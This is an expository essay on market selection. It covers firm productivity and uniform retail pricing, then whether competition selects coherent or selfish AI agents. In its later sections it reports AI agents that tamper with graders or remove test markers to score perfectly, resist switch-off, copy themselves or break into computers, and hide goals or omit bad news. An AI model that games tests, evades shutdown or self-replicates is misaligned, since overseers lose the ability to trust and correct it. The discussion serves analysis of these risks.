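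Each plant might also be maximizing profit under the conditions it faces. If a banker lends cheaply to the first mill because its owner is a friend, and refuses to lend to the second, both owners may still be maximizing profit. Hsieh and Klenow's result is therefore stronger evidence that resources move slowly to more productive plants than that the plants make mistakes.

### Efficient plants and profitable plants

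Most studies of productivity measure revenue, because few firms report how much they physically produce. Suppose one bakery gets 100 loaves from a day's work and sells them at $3, while another gets 80 loaves and sells them at $4 because it is next to a station. The first bakery is more efficient, but it brings in $300 a day while the second brings in $320. A researcher who sees only revenue will rank the second bakery as more efficient.

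Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying American plants that made simple products, such as bread, concrete and ice, for which the census recorded both quantities and revenue. Plants that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge less, while plants that earned more revenue from the same inputs tended to charge more. Efficiency and strong demand both helped plants survive, but they had opposite effects on price. Earlier studies that relied on revenue had mixed the two and understated how much each mattered.

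So the market selects for profitability, and efficiency is only one source of it. This supports Friedman's argument, which was about returns, and studies based on revenue may make selection look weaker than it is. But some plants may survive mainly because of their location, like a bakery next to a station. The study also doesn't test whether the surviving plants could have made more money by charging a different price.

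### Whether better firms grow faster

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, looked for selection in the growth of Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees, from about 1990 to 2004. They began by splitting the growth of each industry's productivity into three parts:

Δ*A* = Σ *s*·Δ*π* + Σ Δ*s*·*π* + Σ Δ*s*·Δ*π*

Here *A* is the industry's productivity, *π* and *s* are a firm's productivity and its share of the industry at the start of the year, and Δ means the change over the year. The first sum is the *within* part, which comes from firms changing their own productivity. The second is the *between* part, which comes from more productive firms gaining share. The third, the interaction, is positive when the firms that improve also gain share.

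Suppose two bakeries each employ half of a town's bakers. A baker adds $60,000 of value a year at the first and $40,000 at the second, so the average is $50,000. A year later, the first employs 60% of the bakers, and a baker at the second adds $45,000. The average is now $54,000. Of the $4,000 increase, the within term is $2,500, the between term is $2,000, and the interaction term is −$500, because the bakery that improved now employs a smaller share of the bakers.

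The table shows the average results for real industries, as percentages of total productivity growth.

| Country and measure of share | Within | Between | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, employment | 104% | 41% | −45% |
| France, employment | 121% | 63% | −85% |
| Italy, sales | 153% | −30% | −23% |
| France, sales | 89% | 12% | −1% |

The within part is the largest in every row. When share is measured by employment, the between part is sizable too, but the negative interaction more than cancels it. A firm that lays off workers will often raise its output per worker and lose employment share at the same time, so the negative interaction need not mean that firms lose business by becoming more productive. Measuring share by sales avoids this problem, and by that measure more productive firms gained a little share in France and lost some in Italy. The results vary widely across industries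 and years, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

Bottazzi and colleagues then examined the firms individually. If profits finance growth, as in Nelson and Winter's model, productive firms should earn higher profits and profitable firms should grow faster. Productivity and profitability were strongly linked in both countries, but profitability accounted for only about 5% of the variation in growth rates in most industries.

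These firms may be right not to expand. A bakery may earn an excellent profit in its own neighborhood and expect none from a second shop across town. Its owner should expand only if the *next* dollar invested would be profitable, but the data measure the return on money already invested. We therefore can't tell from the study whether a firm sensibly stopped growing or missed an opportunity. In either case, the firm's methods don't spread through the industry by its own growth.

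Another weakness of the study was that its main regressions compared each firm with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference between firms. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, pointed out that this could seriously understate selection, which depends on those differences. Using a method that accounts for each firm's average productivity, they studied 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007.

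The link between productivity and growth was still weak in all four countries. It was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms, and a recent improvement in a firm's relative productivity mattered more than how productive it already was. Both studies measured productivity by value added, so they have the problem Foster and her colleagues identified. Neither study includes the effect of firms closing.

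### One price for every store

Large retail chains are a good place to look for missed profit, because they have survived for decades and change thousands of prices a week. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) used scanner data from 2006 to 2014 to examine the prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores from 64 American chains. Most chains charged nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though some stores had much richer customers or many more nearby competitors than others.

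To find out what this cost, DellaVigna and Gentzkow used a model that leads to Robinson's formula. For each store they estimated *e*, the *elasticity* of demand, as the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. They measured it mainly from sales that a chain ran in many regions at once, since local demand has little to do with the timing of these. Rearranged, the formula gives the most profitable price as

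*P* = MC × *e* / (*e* − 1)

where MC is marginal cost. Within a typical chain, *e* ranges from about 2.2 at stores whose customers care less about price to about 2.8 at stores where they care more. An item that costs the chain $2 should then sell for $3.64 at the first kind of store and $3.10 at the second, a difference of 17%. The actual difference averaged 0.4%.

The median chain could have earned $16.1 million more a year, or 1.6% of revenue, by adjusting prices to each store. The chains did much better at setting their overall price level. Chains with richer customers charged more than other chains by roughly the amount the model predicts.

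DellaVigna and Gentzkow checked many of the hidden costs that could justify uniform prices:

- **Different costs at different stores.** Wholesale costs, which make up about three quarters of the total, hardly vary by location. Wages and rents are probably higher in richer areas, which would be a reason to charge more there.
- **Demand in the long run.** A short sale may attract people who are only stocking up. But 114 stores changed owners during the period, and their prices jumped to those of the new chain and stayed there. These lasting changes gave a smaller average elasticity (1.4, compared with 2.0 from weekly prices), but mostly the same stores had price-sensitive customers.
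- **Angry customers.** Some managers feared a backlash. Yet few shoppers compare prices in Akron with prices in Milwaukee, and grocery chains that sell gasoline already charge different prices for it at different stores.
- **The work of setting prices.** Even a crude rule that adjusted all of a store's prices for local income would capture large gains.

They suspected that the main cause was inertia, including pricing teams with limited skills and managers who would be blamed if an experiment failed. One former executive told them that uniform pricing was probably a missed opportunity, but that there were "many other missed opportunities and this may be one of the smaller ones". Managers' limited attention is a kind of hidden constraint, but a firm that misses many opportunities for this reason is not maximizing profit.

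Uniform pricing may also raise profits by softening competition. A chain committed to one national price can't cut prices in a single town to fight a local rival, so the rival has less reason to cut its own. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) reports a Columbia Business School study of digital cameras, covering 11 million observations in 1,600 local markets, which found that national pricing can be more profitable for large chains for this reason. DellaVigna and Gentzkow could not rule this out for groceries, but they found no sign that stores with competitors nearby had more uniform prices than stores without them.

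DellaVigna and Gentzkow also found that the selection of products within a chain hardly varied with local income. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, found that uniformity differs from product to product within food categories, so a single figure for a whole chain hides some variation. They study the price levels that shoppers face in rich and poor cities and don't estimate how much profit the chains lose.

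If the loss is real, Alchian's relative standard helps explain why it can last. A chain that gives up 1.6% of revenue is in little danger while its competitors do the same. If one chain switched to local pricing, part of its gain would come from raising prices in richer areas, which would not hurt its rivals there. A practice can also spread without being the best one. The stores that changed owners took on the buyer's prices and product range together, much as Nelson and Winter's routines come in bundles.

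### The pace of selection

Closure is common among new firms. Bottazzi and colleagues cite evidence that about half of them fail within five years in every country with data. Selection among established firms is harder to see, but a weak relationship can still matter if it lasts long enough. Dosi and colleagues summarize the Italian and French results as showing that productivity explains 3–5% of the variation in growth rates. Suppose the figure is 4%, and that yearly growth rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about what Dosi and colleagues found in France. A firm whose productivity is one standard deviation above its rivals' would then grow faster by

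√0.04 × 20 = 4 percentage points a year

A firm that kept this lead would double in size relative to its rivals in about 17 years. If the firms with the better method started with 1% of the industry, they would need about 115 years to reach half. That is faster than the 480 years in the earlier example of firms returning 5% and 4%, but still very slow.

The estimate of 115 years may be too low, because when Bottazzi and colleagues averaged each firm's results over periods of four or five years, they found no reliable link between productivity and growth in about half of the industries. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out closures and firms that copy a better method. Copying counts as part of the within component, which was the largest source of productivity growth in both countries, so competition may have much of its effect by putting pressure on firms to improve. The decompositions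 can't separate improvements made under that pressure from those that firms would have made anyway. Improvement within firms can also be much faster. The Indian plants raised their productivity by 17% in a year, under the same owners and without any rival having to close.

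## Who selects AI agents and what gets copied

A bakery that keeps losing money has to close, even if nobody works out what it did wrong. An AI agent rarely has its own money to lose, so if it wastes its user's money, it keeps running until somebody notices and replaces it. To apply the selection argument to AI agents, we therefore need to know who decides which agents stay in use and what gets copied from an agent that does well.

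### What can vary and spread

Suppose a travel company sells an agent that books trips. The agent runs on a *model*, a neural network that a developer has trained and rents out. The model's behavior depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The travel company adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions such as "pay up to $40 to save a traveler an hour." It also writes the surrounding software, which searches for flights, remembers customers' preferences and blocks large payments. Selection could act on any of these parts, on the finished product or on the whole company.

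| Unit | How new variants arise | How it spreads | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developers train a new one or adjust an old one | Developers run more copies, or train another model on its outputs | The developer stops offering it |
| System prompt | Employees or other AI systems rewrite it | People paste it into other agents | Someone replaces the text |
| Surrounding software | Programmers add tools, memory or limits | Other companies install or imitate it | The company rewrites it |
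| Product | Companies combine the parts differently | More customers buy it | Customers cancel |
| Deploying company | Entrepreneurs start new ones | It expands, or rivals imitate it | It runs out of money |

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats families of models as the unit of selection. A family multiplies when developers deploy more copies of a model or train another model on its outputs (distillation). Families vary through training, and they compete for computing power, capital and attention.

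One part can succeed while another fails. If the travel company finds a cheaper model that follows the same prompt, it keeps the prompt and the old model loses a customer. If the company goes bankrupt because its rent is too high, the prompt disappears, but other companies still use the model. To produce agents with coherent goals of their own, commerce would have to favor *models* that value an hour consistently, not just products whose payment software blocks the inconsistent purchases.

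The parts also spread in bundles, like Nelson and Winter's routines. Customers may choose a model because it writes good code, and the way it buys flights then spreads too, even though no customer chose it for that. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check whether the whole system around a model can evolve, not only the model.

### Where the match with firms is poor

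A successful agent can spread much faster than a successful firm. A baker has to save up for a second shop, while a company with enough computing power can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon. The earlier examples, in which a slightly better rule took centuries to take over an industry, are therefore a poor guide to the speed of selection among AI agents. But other conditions for selection are harder to meet.

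Market selection requires variety. Suppose customers can choose among 10,000 businesses that each write a different prompt, but the businesses rent only five models between them. If all five models value an hour of time inconsistently, competition cannot select a model that values it consistently.

One customer dropping an agent also has little effect on how widely the underlying model is used, because identical copies keep working for other customers. The model becomes rarer only if many customers drop it or the developer withdraws it.

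Identical copies also make the same mistakes, so they can all fail together, like Kuhle's rational entrepreneurs. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply similar reasoning to an AI agent in *Alignment by Socialization*. In 80% of rounds, the agent's environment rewards finishing the task, and in the other 20% it rewards following a rule of conduct. If copies that choose wrongly leave no successors, the line grows fastest in the long run when 80% of the copies do the task and 20% follow the rule. Developers can restart a failed agent from a saved file, though, so one bad round seldom ends a line of models.

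Winter's argument requires firms to keep their rules long enough for the profitable ones to spread, but AI developers replace even successful models with redesigned ones. Suppose customers prefer a model because it spends their money consistently, and the developer trains the next version mainly on programming. The new version may spend less consistently, and customers may still switch to it because it is better at everything else.

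Investors can also keep an unprofitable agent in use. Suppose each booking an agent makes is worth $2 to a travel company and costs the developer $3 in computing, but the developer charges only $1. The travel company will keep the agent, even though each booking costs $1 more to make than it is worth. A rival that could do the same work for $1.50, but had no investors to cover its losses, would lose the sale. Leading AI developers have spent more than they earned for years, and investors have covered the difference. An agent's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it makes more money than it costs to run.

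### Selection by the market and change by training

A company can come to pursue profit because competition drives its less profitable rivals out of business, or because it pays bonuses for profit until its managers behave differently. The second process doesn't require any company to close.

Developers can shape an AI model's behavior before it has any customers. During training, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely.

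An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates the two processes:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*·Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is some trait of an agent, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar means an average. The first term is the change that occurs because agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the change between each agent and its successors.

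Suppose two types of purchasing agent are equally common. Type A spends consistently in 90% of its purchases and type B in 60%, for an average of 75%. Customers' choices then lead to three A agents for every B agent, which raises the average to 82.5%. The developers then retrain both types until they spend consistently in 95% of purchases. Selection accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 20-point gain, and training for 12.5. Someone who saw only the first and last averages might attribute the whole gain to selection. Studies of real industries face the same problem when they separate productivity growth due to better firms gaining market share from growth due to firms improving.

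Training can also be much faster. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, simulated a population after a change in its environment. In each generation one of two actions succeeds, and only individuals who chose it leave copies. The change raises the first action's chance of success from 40% to 60%. Here too a line of copies grows fastest by matching the odds, which now means choosing the first action 60% of the time, but only one individual in 10,000 starts in a line that does so. The table shows how many generations the population needs to recover 99% of the growth it is losing.

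| Process | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, and learning that copies inherit | 22 |
| The same, and a search that tries one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

The exact numbers depend on Lo and Zhao's settings, such as the assumption that learning closes a tenth of the gap in each generation. But selection takes time because a rare type must first multiply, while learning changes the common type directly.

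The market can still influence training, because developers want to sell their models and may score them on what they think customers will pay for. The result then depends on how good the score is. If the scoring in the simulation wrongly favors choosing the first action 70% of the time, learning and search soon bring nearly all of the population to 70%, and more search only gets them there sooner. Selection still favors the few who choose it 60% of the time, but by Lo and Zhao's formulas they would need about 400 generations to become half of the population.

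Lo and Zhao mention a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for whether agents made up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. In a larger episode in the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks. Brennan and colleagues report that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, but add that this doesn't reveal how the agents came to behave that way.

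### Does competition favor selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armed forces will tend to produce selfish AI agents. He calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it usually favors selfish behavior.

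For the first premise, Hendrycks argues that AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates. He counts even a model trained from scratch as inheriting from earlier ones if its developer reuses their design, data or training environment. This partly answers the worry about redesign, but the particular trait that helped the old version spread must also persist in the new one.

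For the second premise, he imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. In another example, one agent is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The entangled agent is more likely to survive. An agent can also spread if it only appears useful.

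As historical evidence, Hendrycks cites the shift from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose explicit rules people could inspect, to systems that learn for themselves and are much harder to understand. Developers gave up transparency because the newer systems performed better. This is good evidence that competition can erode a safety property, but not that AI systems have become more selfish.

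Selfishness is also a different trait from coherence, so evidence that commerce favors one does not show that it favors the other. An agent that buys for an office, always pays up to $40 to save an hour, and lets anyone switch it off is coherent but not selfish. Another agent may resist being switched off and still contradict itself in every purchase.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and breeders have made many dogs obedient and gentle by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses the criteria.

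They borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. AI development is less so in several ways:

- **Developers borrow from each other.** A good idea spreads across competing models, so there are no separate family lines for selection to act on.
- **Designs change in leaps.** A new model may replace the old design altogether, while organisms usually change in small steps.
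- **People choose with foresight.** They decide what to build, test and release.

Boudry and Friederich's argument depends most on who controls the reproduction of AI systems. They call the systems *domesticated* as long as people have that control. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could likewise select the deadliest AI weapons.

Competition could still lead to a result that no single company wants. Boudry and Friederich respond to this concern by pointing to aviation, which became safer under intense competition because passengers and regulators demanded it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But airliner crashes are public, whereas a customer whose agent leaves bad news out of its reports may never find out and so will keep paying for the agent.

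They also consider an AI system that understands how people select AI systems and hides its selfish goals. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so selection doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but the risk remains if training can produce such a system.

Domestication does not count against commercial selection for coherence either. Businesses may want agents that spend consistently, as shepherds want dogs that obey. If they do, and can recognize such agents, deliberate choice could produce them faster than blind selection would.

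### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026 by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, uses the distinction between breeding and blind selection in its warning. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the criteria of success and control which systems reproduce. For example, a company might test fifty versions of its booking agent every night and keep the best. In an *ecosystem scenario*, systems multiply according to their success in an open environment. For example, an agent might earn money online, rent a server with it and install a copy of itself there. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, announced the paper with a call for absolute and complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

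The market for AI agents partly fits both scenarios. Each business chooses its own agent, as a breeder would, but nobody controls which agents become common overall. If thousands of offices each keep whichever agent is hardest to replace, such agents will spread without anyone wanting them to.

Boudry replied to the paper in a *PNAS* commentary and made his case to general readers in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the paper overstated how near it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behavior and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about 90% of the time.

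They also argued that an AI system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which could help it reproduce without permission. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. These experiments show that AI systems can take one of the steps toward an ecosystem scenario. Each copy still needs computing power to run, though, so copies become more common only if they can keep getting more of it.

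Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The reply appeals to the precautionary principle, under which people should guard against serious harm without waiting for certainty. That may be a good reason to regulate early, but it doesn't make an ecosystem scenario more likely.

Lo and Zhao modeled how human control over copying might weaken. In their model, an aligned AI system uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed one uses all of its resources to copy itself. The help makes people better able to support all AI systems, including self-directed ones, so it gives aligned systems no advantage. Aligned systems gain an advantage if a shared failure stops a whole family of systems at once and people restart the helpful ones first. This requires people to know which systems helped, and it stops working once AI systems can restart themselves. Checking which systems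 helped takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits, each person has a reason to leave it to others. A business might likewise skip an expensive test of its agents and hope that other customers will run it.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) suggests using objective criteria instead of human judgment to decide which systems to copy. That would make it harder for an agent to spread by charming its users, but it might not have stopped the agent that removed the markers, which had passed an automatic test.

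### When prices do the selecting

A market could in principle avoid these problems if buyers could tell from prices which agents to avoid. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models when this is possible. In its economy, machines use electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine lasts one period. Its software contains a number, *h*, and the machine makes *h* copies of itself, software included, before it makes anything for people. Profit-maximizing firms buy the machines and decide how much electricity to give them.

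People do best when *h* is 1, so that each machine replaces itself once and uses the rest of its electricity to make consumer goods. Suppose a software error then produces a few machines with *h* = 1.01. If each gets as much electricity as a normal machine, their number grows by 1% per period while the number of normal machines stays the same.

If buyers know exactly what software each machine has, prices can stop the spread of machines that make too many copies of themselves. Such a machine can have a price of zero. The firm that owns it then earns nothing from the extra copies, so the firm won't supply enough electricity to make them. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones sell for the same price, get the same electricity and spread. The only stable outcome is then that machines produce only more machines, which leaves people with nothing to consume.

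Real buyers are somewhere in between. In Ely and Szentes's third case, buyers see a reading of how many copies the seller's machine made, with a random error of up to *a* in either direction. A normal machine can produce any reading from 1 − *a* to 1 + *a*, so only a reading above 1 + *a* gives a faulty one away. Even if firms scrap every machine with such a reading, the faulty type multiplies in each period by

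*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no more than *x*. Ely and Szentes proved that this is greater than 1 for some values of *h* just above 1, however accurate the readings are. The table gives an example with errors of up to 0.1, in which large errors are steadily rarer than small ones.

| *h* | Chance that the reading exposes the fault | Growth per period |
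|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | × 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | × 1.005 |
| 1.03 | 4.5% | × 0.984 |
| 1.10 | 50% | × 0.55 |

Prices eliminate machines that make far too many copies of themselves, but not those that make slightly too many. In the example, a fault one-tenth the size produces one-tenth as many extra copies but is only one-hundredth as likely to be exposed. More accurate readings make the undetected faults smaller without eliminating them, so the efficient outcome is never stable. The only stable outcome is again the one with no consumer goods.

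This drastic conclusion depends on some strong assumptions. The proof requires very large errors to become gradually rarer up to the limit. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally common, a machine with *h* = 1.01 would reveal its type 5% of the time, and scrapping would be enough to eliminate that type. The theorem also shows which outcomes are stable, but not how soon an economy would reach them. With the errors in the table, machines with *h* = 1.01 would need about 1,900 periods to grow from one in 10,000 to half of all machines, even if prices did not change.

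Ely and Szentes also assume that people cannot edit the software and that every machine installs its own software in the machines it makes. AI developers still decide what goes into their next model, although they increasingly use AI to build it. Ely and Szentes's model applies better to a future in which AI systems build their successors and firms judge them mainly by results.

Every firm in the model maximizes profit, but the economy ends up producing nothing that people want. As in Blume and Easley's economy of cups and saucers, the survival of profit-maximizing firms does not guarantee a good outcome for the whole market. The machines that take over have no goals in the model. They spread because of a fixed rule for dividing their output, and they would spread just as fast if they had no aim of making copies.

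## Experiments with artificial agents in markets

Ely and Szentes's machines are theoretical, but researchers have also run working programs in simulated markets and recorded their behavior. The earliest experiments, which involved no selection, tested how orderly a market can look when none of the traders pursues a goal. Their results provide a baseline for the newer experiments with AI agents.

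### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker imagined consumers who spend their whole budget but choose at random what to buy. Suppose each has $60 a month for coffee and tea, and coffee costs $3 a bag. Each can buy between 0 and 20 bags of coffee, and if every split of the money is equally likely, the average is 10. When the price rises to $4, nobody can buy more than 15 bags, so the average falls to 7.5, even though consumers still choose at random.

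The average also looks deliberate, because it is exactly what a textbook maximizer would buy if they always preferred to spend half their money on coffee. Yet any one of these consumers might buy 18 bags in March and 2 in April at the same price.

For producers, Becker's argument relied on losses instead of budgets. More firms can cover their costs at a high price than at a low one, so supply rises with price however firms make their decisions. He concluded that economic theory was much more compatible with irrational behavior than people had suspected.

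Becker meant this as a defense of the textbook theory. But a blog post, *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), argues that if budgets and losses produce the result by themselves, the result is no reason to assume that anybody maximizes. Moscati (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, also finds the as-if defense "weak" when judged from Becker's model.

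Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not really removed rationality, because Becker's consumers still take market prices as given (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). A thoroughly random shopper might offer $9 for a $3 bag of coffee.

### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder compared human traders with two types of program in a *double auction*, where buyers and sellers both announce prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Both types of program picked prices at random, and neither learned anything or tried to make a profit. The first type could trade at a loss. The second type could not, so a buyer bid no more than the item was worth to it, and a seller asked for no less than the item's cost.

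Gode and Sunder measured *allocative efficiency*, the share of the largest possible gain from trade that the traders obtained. The programs that avoided losses scored close to 100%. According to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021), their scores were almost indistinguishable from those of the human traders.

A small example shows why random prices can reduce efficiency so little. Two people are each selling a concert ticket, worth $2 to one and $4 to the other, and three buyers value a ticket at $10, $8 and $4. If the $10 and $8 buyers get the tickets, the total gain is $18 − $6 = $12, the largest possible. Whether they pay $4 or $7 doesn't change the total, because whatever a buyer loses on the price, a seller gains. In this example, efficiency falls only if the $4 buyer gets a ticket or a ticket goes unsold.

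If the sellers chose two buyers at random, the expected gain would be $8.67, or 72% of the maximum. If each buyer instead bid a random amount between zero and what the ticket is worth to them, and the two highest bids won, the expected gain would be $10.13, or 84%. It is higher because the buyer who values a ticket at $4 can't bid more than that and usually loses. In Gode and Sunder's auctions, the sellers had limits too, and traders could keep making offers, so they were less likely to miss a profitable trade.

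In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997), Gode and Sunder later attributed the high efficiency to the rules of the market, provided that traders stay within them. But the random programs did worse than people on *profit dispersion*, which measures how far each trader's profit is from what theory predicts. Efficiency depends only on the traders' total profit, so in the ticket example, the buyer who values a ticket at $10 might pay $9 one day and $3 the next without affecting it.

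The rule against losses also produces some of the results that people usually credit to intelligence. To follow it, a trader has to know what the item is worth and never bid above that. The rule resembles accounting software that stops an office's purchasing agent from overpaying. Without such a rule, the market would have to remove the traders who overpay.

No trader in these auctions went bankrupt or copied another, so selection, learning and imitation played no part. Gode and Sunder wrote the trading programs without coherent goals, so they didn't need to measure whether the traders had them. Their result supports a version of the market claim in which individual traders don't even behave like maximizers. The efficiency of a market of AI agents would therefore be poor evidence about the agents in it.

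### Bankruptcy and inherited prompts

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added bankruptcy and inheritance. In each run, 20 agents worked on the same arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. A typical problem was (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking turned off and differed only in their system prompts. The first 20 prompts were the model's rewrites of a plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions.

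Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The two markets then differed in what they charged for:

- **The accuracy market** fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer and let it write as much as it liked.
- **The token market** had no fines but charged one unit for each token of output. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

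When an agent's balance fell below zero, the simulation removed it. To make a replacement, it picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt. Neither Claude nor the agents were given the payment rule. The agents also had no access to their balances, to whether their answers were right, or to anything from earlier rounds, so they could not have been trying to give the answers the market rewarded.

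An agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80% of the time to break even, but the first agents were right only 37% of the time and lost an average of 215 units a round. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, and one that used the starting average of 309 would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

The table gives averages over ten runs of each market, and of a third condition that served as a control.

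| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the neutral control, agents answered the same questions but earned and paid nothing. Each round, the simulation removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewrites of other randomly chosen prompts. Prompts still varied and were inherited, but none was more likely to survive than another. Without this control, a change caused by how Claude rewrites prompts could look like an effect of market selection.

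In the neutral control, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, compared with 57 in the accuracy market. With only ten runs, the neutral rise could be chance, but it suggests that Claude tends to rewrite a short prompt into one that asks for more careful work. We can't subtract 29 from 57 to find the effect of selection, because the neutral control replaced agents more than twice as often as the accuracy market and so gave rewriting more opportunity to change them. Comparing the final rounds, Pilgrim and colleagues attributed the higher accuracy in the accuracy market and both declines in the token market to selection, but they could not attribute the longer answers in the accuracy market to it.

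The clearest result is the fall in accuracy in the token market, from 37% to 10%, since selection there had to overcome any drift toward careful work. The market charged for length regardless of accuracy, but accuracy fell because the model multiplies large numbers much better when it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Accuracy and length are *correlated traits*, meaning they share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between them was 0.82, and it was nearly as strong in the neutral control.

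Late in the token market, one surviving prompt included the line "You are a silent calculator", and another included "Do not write a single word". Surviving prompts from the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check. The silent agents had no information about money, although a reader who saw only them might guess that they were trying to save it.

Selection also reduced variety quickly. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. On average, five founders' lines survived in the accuracy market and almost seven in the neutral control.

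Even the winning line in the token market may not have been profitable. At 160 tokens, the average agent in the last round was still losing 60 units, although the average may combine some profitable agents with a few wordy ones. The market kept going because each agent that replaced a bankrupt one brought in 1,000 units. About two agents went bankrupt each round, so this new money nearly matched the 2,000 units paid for answers. The survivors had done better than their rivals, as Alchian's relative standard requires, but outside funds covered much of the cost.

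Most of the change in this experiment came from selection among prompts, with a smaller contribution from rewriting, while the model stayed the same. The experiment used one model and one task, and the agents never traded or communicated. The researchers also decided in advance that the five richest agents would be the parents, so the setup is close to a breeder scenario in which a payment rule determines which agents reproduce. Pilgrim and colleagues describe it as akin to an evolutionary algorithm. For the dispute between Hendrycks and Boudry, the experiment provides an example of selection among AI agents, but not evidence that such selection is common outside the laboratory.

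These experiments measured accuracy and length, not the coherence of goals. The same method could test whether selection for profit favors coherent agents if the task were different, such as a series of purchases. Correlated traits would be a problem, since coherence might rise or fall because it is linked to something else the market charges for.

### Agents that bid for work

In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents pay each other for the right to act. Each agent consists of a prompt that determines when it should act, another that determines what it does, a fixed bid and a sum of money. All the agents in a population share one unchanging model. At each step of a task, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward for its action.

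For example, suppose three agents answer a question about a company's accounts. The first bids $2 to find the right document and pays this to the system. The second bids $5 to extract a figure and pays this to the first. The third bids $8 to write the answer, pays this to the second, and receives $10 for the answer. They make $3, $3 and $2, so agents early in the chain can earn money from a reward that goes only to the last one. The second agent would have lost its $5 if it had extracted nonsense and no other agent had bid to continue.

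Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the system removes those that run out of money. It makes new agents by varying the prompts of rich agents and by amending the prompts of failed ones to correct their mistakes. The first time a newcomer is eligible to act, the system sets the newcomer's bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so it always gets at least one chance.

Qi and colleagues proved a selection theorem about these auctions. Take a situation that keeps recurring. Let *V\** be the average amount that the best possible agent for it would receive, including the payment from the next agent, and let *ε* be the most by which a newcomer outbids the others. In the long run, the highest bid *β* among the agents that last satisfies

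*V\** − *ε* ≤ *β* ≤ *V\**

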